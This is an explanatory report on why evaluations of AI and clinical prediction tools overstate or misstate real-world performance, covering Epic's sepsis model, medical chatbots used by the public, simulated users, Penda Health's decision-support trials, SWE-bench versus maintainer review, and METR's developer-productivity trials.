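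Version 2 did better at every site and at every threshold. Its AUROC per encounter ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the predictive value was 13% to 26%, up from 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician had recognized sepsis, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the worst weakness of version 1 was mostly gone. In Epic's own tests, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. One site fell just short of that range and two exceeded it, which leaves little or no demonstration gap on this measure.

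The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, even with no fault in the model.

One exclusion makes the results look better than what staff would experience. Version 2's scores aren't dependable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching 42% of the total.

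The alarm's measured performance may also be too high because the alarm was live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. An alert could therefore make it more likely that the patient was counted as having sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the effect was small.

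### The same patients, counted two ways

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals, without local retraining and with the alerts hidden from staff. They first scored it per patient stay and found an AUROC of 0.86, which most people would call excellent.

The model still raised many false alarms, because sepsis occurred in only 1,049 of the 31,951 stays (3.3%). At a threshold of 25, the model caught 650 of these cases, a sensitivity of 62%. Its specificity was 87.6%, so it wrongly flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 stays without sepsis, or about 3,830. Of the roughly 4,480 stays it flagged, 14.5% had sepsis. This percentage is the predictive value, and it amounts to about six false alerts for every true one. For half of the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity,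 the specificity would have to be about 98%.

Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated the predictions by hour instead of by patient. For each hour, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Two invented patients show how this can happen. Anna develops sepsis 40 hours after she arrives, and the alarm goes off at hours 5, 15, 25 and 36. Ben never develops sepsis but sets off the alarm five times during a long stay.

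1. To score Anna's stay, the evaluator looks at the eight hours before her sepsis began and takes the highest score. The alert at hour 36 makes her a success. Her three earlier alerts fall outside the window and disappear from the count.
2. To score Ben's stay, the evaluator takes his highest score from the whole stay. His five alerts count as one error.
3. The per-patient count is therefore one true alert and one false one, a predictive value of 50%.
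4. The nurses, however, answered nine alerts. Only the one at hour 36 came within eight hours before sepsis, so the predictive value per alert is 11%.

The first step uses information that nobody has at the time. The evaluator knows when Anna's sepsis began and picks the window to match, while a nurse at hour 5 can't tell whether this is the alert that matters. Short stays also raise the model's score. At the Boston hospitals, half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, which gave the alarm little time to go off by mistake.

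Taking each patient's highest score can instead make a model look worse when patients without sepsis stay longer, because every extra hour is another chance for a high score. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. Scoring by each patient's peak gave about the same AUROC as scoring every hour. When the researchers matched the observation periods of patients with and without sepsis, the peak-based AUROC rose by 0.08. The size and direction of the distortion therefore depend on how long patients in each group stay.

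Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by silencing the alarm for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off early false alerts, and the muting then hides the alert that would have come at the right time. Half a day after admission, there were 4 correct alerts, 79 false ones and 37 missed cases with muting, according to the paper's supplement.

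That 0.53 is partly due to the scoring rule. An alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false because it is too early, and the muted prediction six hours later counts as a miss. But ten hours' warning might be useful to a nurse who monitored the patient after the first alert.

Other evaluations of version 2 found a smaller difference between the two ways of counting. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) silently tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, another Boston-area hospital system.

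| Study of version 2 | Set-up | AUROC per stay | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Live, locally retrained | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Silent, locally trained | 0.89 | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Silent, not retrained | 0.86 | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |

Local training may explain some of the difference in the last column, but the figures per stay are too close to make that obvious. The averaging method may matter too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. An AUROC calculated over all predictions at once also gives a model credit for scoring patients higher just after they arrive, when sepsis is most common. Averaging by hour removes that credit and gives a lot of weight to later hours, which have few cases.

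The results differ much less on the burden for staff. Wong and colleagues found a predictive value per prediction of 3% to 5% when only sepsis within the next 12 hours counted, very close to the 4% in Tuttle's study. Staff at their hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in time.

### Definitions and local tuning

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the 2021 study, told Malcom that the two sides defined sepsis differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and treated the moment a clinician intervened as its onset. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

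Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis to measure how much the choice of definition can matter. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for federal quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the definition used for public-health surveillance. Sepsis-3 is common in research, and the model was trained on it. Differences in definition probably explain part of the disagreement between Epic and Michigan over version 1. They can't explain the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 in Kamran's study or from 0.86 to 0.62 in Tuttle's, because each study used one definition throughout.

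Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, also has a flaw that no choice of threshold will fix. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if somebody ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the staff never noticed the sepsis, the patient is recorded as not having it, and an alert counts as false even though these are the patients who most need an alarm.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. In its more recent reply to critics, Epic pointed out that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that the current one has local tuning built in. The results for version 2 support Epic's reply. But by Epic's own count,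 more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, and for them the old results are the relevant ones.

The evidence for local tuning is encouraging but indirect. At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained model scored 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's own tests, whereas models usually score lower at new hospitals than in their developers' tests. But the untuned model in Tuttle's study reached 0.86 per stay, and none of the three studies ran tuned and untuned copies on the same patients. That comparison would be easy, since both copies could run without alerting staff.

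### What to do before switching it on

*Silent running* means running a system on live cases and storing its output where staff can't see it. Dutta and Tuttle both used it. Hidden alerts can't change what doctors order, so they can't cause the outcomes they predict. The hospital also sees its own missing blood counts and late entries, and can choose a threshold from its own results before anyone has to answer an alert.

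A silent run can't show whether patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes from Epic's model, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% once alerts began. That study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the new alerts led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alarm saved nobody. Telling these two explanations apart requires a field trial with a comparison group.

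A hospital should validate the system on its own patients before buying it or switching it on, and should not rely on an overall figure alone. The University of Michigan summary *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. Dutta and colleagues found differences even within one health system, where version 2 had an AUROC per prediction of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The results should also include patients the system can't score, and count those who had sepsis but got no alert as missed cases.

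The evaluator should also count whatever the user has to deal with. For a nurse, this is the number of alerts in a shift, the share that are right, and how many concern patients already on antibiotics. The same applies to a language model that checks manuscripts for errors. Suppose a journal tries one on 100 manuscripts, ten of which contain a serious error, and the model finds eight of the ten. Its sensitivity per manuscript is 80%. If it writes six comments on every manuscript, and only one comment identifies each of the eight errors, the editors must read 600 comments to find the eight that matter. The journal could learn this by running the model silently for a month, storing its comments without showing them to editors, and then comparing them with what its reviewers found.

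## Medical chatbots tested alone and with the public

Epic's alarm takes its information directly from the hospital record, but a medical chatbot relies on a person for it. That person may not know which symptoms matter, and then has to decide what to do with the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much goes wrong at these steps by giving the same ten medical problems to language models working alone and to members of the public using those models. They also checked whether two cheaper tests, exam questions and simulated patients, could have predicted the public's results.

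### One task, measured with and without people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill in everyday life, with causes ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and their combined lists became the answer key. The scenarios were new, so the models could not have memorised them. They also included irrelevant details, because real patients have to work out which facts matter.

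The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model through a chat window, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, without knowing which. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. Each model also answered the same questions 600 times on its own, using the full text of the scenarios.

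| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone names one | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, at least 60 percentage points more than people using them did. The chatbot users also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. This implies that the control group succeeded in up to about 48% of cases.

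The gap was much smaller for the level of care, because the models weren't very good at this part of the task even alone. They chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Some of the 60 points may come from the scoring. A list of conditions counted as correct if any item on it matched the answer key, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that wrote longer lists had more chances to be right. The level-of-care scores don't have this problem because everyone gave a single answer.

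### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues saved the conversations, which show where the 60 points were lost. About 26 were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition. At least another 34 were lost because the model mentioned one but the participant left it out of their final answer.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant given the gallstones scenario who reported severe stomach pains, but not where they were or how often they came, and was told by the model that it might be indigestion.

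The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to rest in a dark, quiet room, which could have killed a real patient. The participant told to rest had called it a "terrible headache", according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

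Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have trusted the model as they would a person, one of them because "the AI seemed pretty confident". But others steered the conversation away from a model's error, and one apparently held back a symptom to test the model's answer against it.

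Thirty transcripts are enough to show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often. Sixteen of the 30 first messages were incomplete, but the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Few developers can afford to recruit 1,298 people for every new model, so a cheaper test that reveals the same problems would be useful. Bean and colleagues first tried MedQA, a widely used benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected the 236 questions that mentioned a condition in the study's answer key, then compared each model's score on the questions matching a scenario with its users' success on that scenario. The exam score was higher than the users' success rate at naming conditions in all 30 pairings of model and scenario, and higher than their success rate at choosing the level of care in 26. In several pairings, the model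 scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the human results, so they didn't show which scenarios people would find hardest. A test that did show this could have been useful even if it was too easy. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation. Only six of the questions concerned tinnitus, for example, so a single answer moves that score by 17 points. A more basic reason to expect a poor match is that exam questions already include the relevant facts, and many participants went wrong because they didn't supply those facts.

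Simulated patients did not reproduce the real participants' results, though they seem more promising because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario, for 300 conversations in all. These patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. They also behaved far too much alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

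For each model, Bean and colleagues then fitted a straight line to predict real participants' score on a scenario from simulated patients' score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients score 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people also score 10 points higher. A slope of 0 would mean that the simulated scores don't help predict which scenarios real people find hard.

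| Slope of the line | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for level of care somewhat understate how well the simulation separated hard scenarios from easy ones, because nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%. If real people had scored 30% on every scenario where the simulation scored 0%, and 60% wherever it scored 100%, the slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulation had separated the scenarios perfectly. This doesn't explain the results for conditions, where all three slopes are close to zero or negative. However, each line is based on only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide enough that there could still be a modest relationship.

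The same weakness appears outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so the AI systems succeeded more often with them than with real people.

One response is to make the simulated users more difficult. When *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate less clearly, the scores of three medical models fell by 16 to 22 points. Human evaluators rated the realism of the conversations 4.05 out of 5, but realistic conversations don't necessarily predict how often real patients succeed.

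Another response is to train the simulator on real conversations. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants appear to perform substantially worse when tested with simulators built this way. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also tested simulator-trained assistants with people. An assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, which is no better than a tie. An assistant trained with a simulator learned from human data won 58.1%.

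Simulated users are therefore a cheap way to find faults before a study with people. Their success rates shouldn't replace that study unless someone has checked them against real users' success rates on the same kind of task.

### Made-up records and real ones

Made-up test cases can mislead even when a system has no user. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, had seven language models turn the text of breast cancer pathology reports into database entries, such as the site of the tumour. They tested the models on 864 made-up cases and then on 90 real reports, in which clinical experts had marked 6,651 entries. The models scored 93.8% to 99.0% on the made-up cases but 61.8% to 87.7% on the real reports, drops of 11.3 to 32.0 points.

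Those drops come from comparing two different measures. The score on made-up cases is accuracy, which includes 419 cases where there was nothing to find, and the models rarely got those wrong. The score on real reports is recall, also called sensitivity, which here means the share of marked entries that the model got right. Hart and Bergamaschi also report sensitivity on the made-up cases, which allows a direct comparison.

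| Model | Made-up cases, sensitivity | Real reports, recall | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 |

The choice of measure explains only 1 to 4 points of each drop, so most of the gap is real, at least for these models and these 90 reports. The test on real reports may even overstate the models' performance, because the experts didn't mark which entries were absent, so it can't detect entries that a model invented.

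The seven models rank in the same order on the made-up cases as on the real reports. A hospital that used the made-up cases to choose a model would have picked the best one, but it would have expected that model to miss about 2% of entries instead of 12%, and would have planned for far too little checking. It would also have underestimated how much the choice mattered, since the models' scores span 8 points on the made-up cases and 26 on the real reports.

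### Objections to the Bean study

One objection is that the control group could search the web, so the chatbots were compared with a good alternative. That is the right comparison for measuring uplift, but it doesn't show that chatbots are useless to somebody with no other source of advice, because no group in the study went without help.

A more serious objection is that Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much better models have since replaced all three models they tested. They acknowledge that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt whether people using them would benefit.

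Newer models tested alone have had mixed results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 and two competitors answered many patients' questions about breathing problems accurately and safely, but all three sometimes underrated the urgency of a case. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written scenarios, each under 16 conditions. The tool recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in 52% of the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes such failures partly to how the test posed its questions. These studies don't show whether people now get more help from the models. Finding out would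 take another study with people.

The third objection is that participants were reading about an illness they didn't have, which could have led them to do better or worse than real patients would. A real patient may be more frightened, but also has more reason to keep asking, and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered people with real symptoms a Google chatbot through the Fitbit app. 13,917 people completed a conversation with one of five versions, assigned at random. One version ran Gemini 2.0 Flash with few instructions and let the user lead, as consumer chatbots usually do. The other four interviewed the user.

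Breda and colleagues counted a chatbot's answer as correct if its five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician. The interviewing versions were 28% more accurate on average than the version that let the user lead. Two of them asked the questions that medical schools teach and together were correct 78% of the time. The other two chose their own questions and were correct 72% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they could not ask questions of their own.

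These results suggest that a chatbot can recover much of the information that users leave out by asking for it. Bean made the same suggestion to The Star. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the participant believed after reading it. In Bean's study, more of the loss occurred after participants had read the chatbot's answer, and better interviewing may do little to reduce that loss. Also, only 1,228 participants in Breda's study, or 9%, reported a diagnosis, and some may have remembered it wrongly.

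*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test in a working clinic. Before an urgent appointment, 100 patients in Boston talked to AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. Raters who didn't know the source found AMIE's diagnoses about as good as those of the patients' own clinicians, but rated the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

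The study had no comparison group, and it excluded emergencies, mental-health complaints and people whose only device was a phone. The clinicians also received AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so it could have influenced the diagnosis that later served as the correct answer, much as sepsis alerts can influence the orders that define sepsis.

### Language models in the hands of clinicians

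Clinicians should be better than the public at telling good advice from bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and rejected its advice 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

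When physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, their adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. Because citations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right, anyone testing a research assistant that cites its sources should include some wrong answers with plausible citations.

That test still used prepared questions, as does most research in this area. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of the 4,609 studies (0.4%) were prospective randomized trials.

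Some field studies have too few cases to support much of a conclusion. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), cancer specialists at a German hospital made their own decisions on 17 patients and then saw the advice of two small models. The advice led to one real improvement, a reminder about a follow-up examination. The specialists flagged possible hazards in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other. Both models ran on an ordinary laptop, so the study is weak evidence of what leading systems can do.

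The most informative field results come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who did not. The tool uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

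This design avoids some of the problems that Bean's participants had. The clinician doesn't have to think of a question and can't easily overlook a serious warning. Penda had learned from an earlier version, which worked only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits.

Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. GPT-4.1 graded visits in the same way and found reductions of 19% and 22%, so an evaluator who relied on its grades would have reported a larger benefit than the physicians found. The tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Because the reviewers judged visits from those notes, some of the apparent improvement may come from better records rather than better care. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group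 and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial of the tool at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned transfer to a hospital. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

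After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were instead 23% lower with the tool, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the trial randomized clinicians rather than clinics, which left the two groups unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at that clinic regardless of the tool, the raw percentages make the tool look worse than it is.

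Neither version of the result shows or rules out a benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. They report that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial did confirm that the tool improves what clinicians write down. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

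The trial also recorded what clinicians did with the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28%. Much of the good advice therefore had little chance to help anyone, and without the review, researchers could not have told whether the tool had given poor advice or clinicians had failed to act on good advice.

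## Measured gaps in software, laboratory work and driving

In software, as in the Nairobi clinics, an evaluator's judgment of a tool can depend on which result they measure. A project's maintainers can still reject code that passes its automated tests.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug fixes from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and AI companies soon made it a standard part of their announcements. The system being tested gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the system's changes solve the problem and that everything else still works. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the changes and decide whether to merge them into the project.

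METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had attempted 95 tasks each. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. About 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%.

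Part of this 35-point difference comes from the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment the gap is 24 points, and maintainers would still reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

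Some of the rejected changes had bugs or broke other code. Others worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which METR thinks better instructions could often fix. The models also had only one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their work after a first review. The 24-point gap therefore applies to first drafts, and it might be much smaller if a developer passed the maintainer's comments back to the model. However, the study was lenient in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

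The gap may be wider for larger jobs. In an earlier comparison, METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the attempts that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. However, the sample was tiny, and the reviewers knew a model had written the code.

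It isn't clear whether the gap is closing or widening. In the larger study, test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, which would mean the gap is widening. But when METR counted only models that led the field on release, the difference was only 4 points a year, well within the margin of error.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified could also make a system look worse than it was. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working solutions. Others checked for features that the description left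 out.

The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and they lower the scores of strong systems more than those of weak ones. Suppose the tests for those tasks reject every correct solution. A system that can fix 40% of the bugs, spread evenly over the tasks, will score about 33%, or 7 points too low, while a system that can fix all of them will score 84%, or 16 points too low. A benchmark can therefore become less accurate as systems improve, even if its questions stay the same. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

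METR found a much lower rate of wrongly rejected solutions than OpenAI did, on 1 of the 27 tasks it checked. The two results are compatible because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are concentrated. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks have errors.

Contamination raised scores, because the tasks and their solutions come from public projects. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required an option that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced that option.

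Strict tests lowered scores and memorised answers raised them, so a rise from 75% to 81% no longer showed that models had become better programmers. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken too. An automated review counted 200 broken tasks and human engineers counted 249, which leaves 66% to 73% of the tasks sound. The best models had reached 80.3%, so even if they solved every sound task, 8 to 14 points of that score must have come from broken ones. This can happen, for example, because some tests are so lenient that incomplete fixes pass.

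### Grading by the maintainer's standard

A benchmark can also include the maintainer's judgement in its scoring. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that measures whether a maintainer would merge a code change. The grading combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers, which covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

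In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a change that fails any of the rubric's blocking criteria scores zero, however good the rest of it is. Other changes get a weighted total of the rubric's items. If avoiding security holes were a blocking criterion, an elegant fix that opened one would score zero, while a clumsy but safe fix might score 70%. An average score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the changes.

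The new tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one, while another model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Across the six models Cognition lists for both versions, the gap between the best and worst scores grew from 8 points to 22, which shows that the easier tasks had hidden some of the differences between the models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

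A rubric still only approximates the maintainer's judgment, and the maintainer may object to something the rubric leaves out. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products. An outside evaluator could check the scores by showing a sample of graded changes to maintainers who haven't seen the grades, much as METR did.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

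AI-written code that no maintainer would merge as it stands may still save a developer time, or the developer may lose time repairing it. METR measured the effect on time directly in a randomized trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

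Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had saved them roughly 20% of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. The leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Anyone who had inferred from these scores that AI would speed up these developers would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

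METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

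Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps 20 of the 40 out of the trial, the saving on the remaining 80 is 12.5%. Assignment within the trial is still random, but half the tasks that AI speeds up are missing.

METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19% slowdown is a finding about the tools of early 2025, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about current ones. How large the benefit is now is much harder to say, and METR has tried several other methods:

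- **Asking people.** METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. One reason for the difference may be that people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value.
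- **Reading transcripts.** From the records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent, METR (2026) estimated that tasks went 1.5 to 13 times as fast. It treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real benefit.
- **Giving everyone AI.** In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6. Nobody has to work without AI in this design, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI at all.

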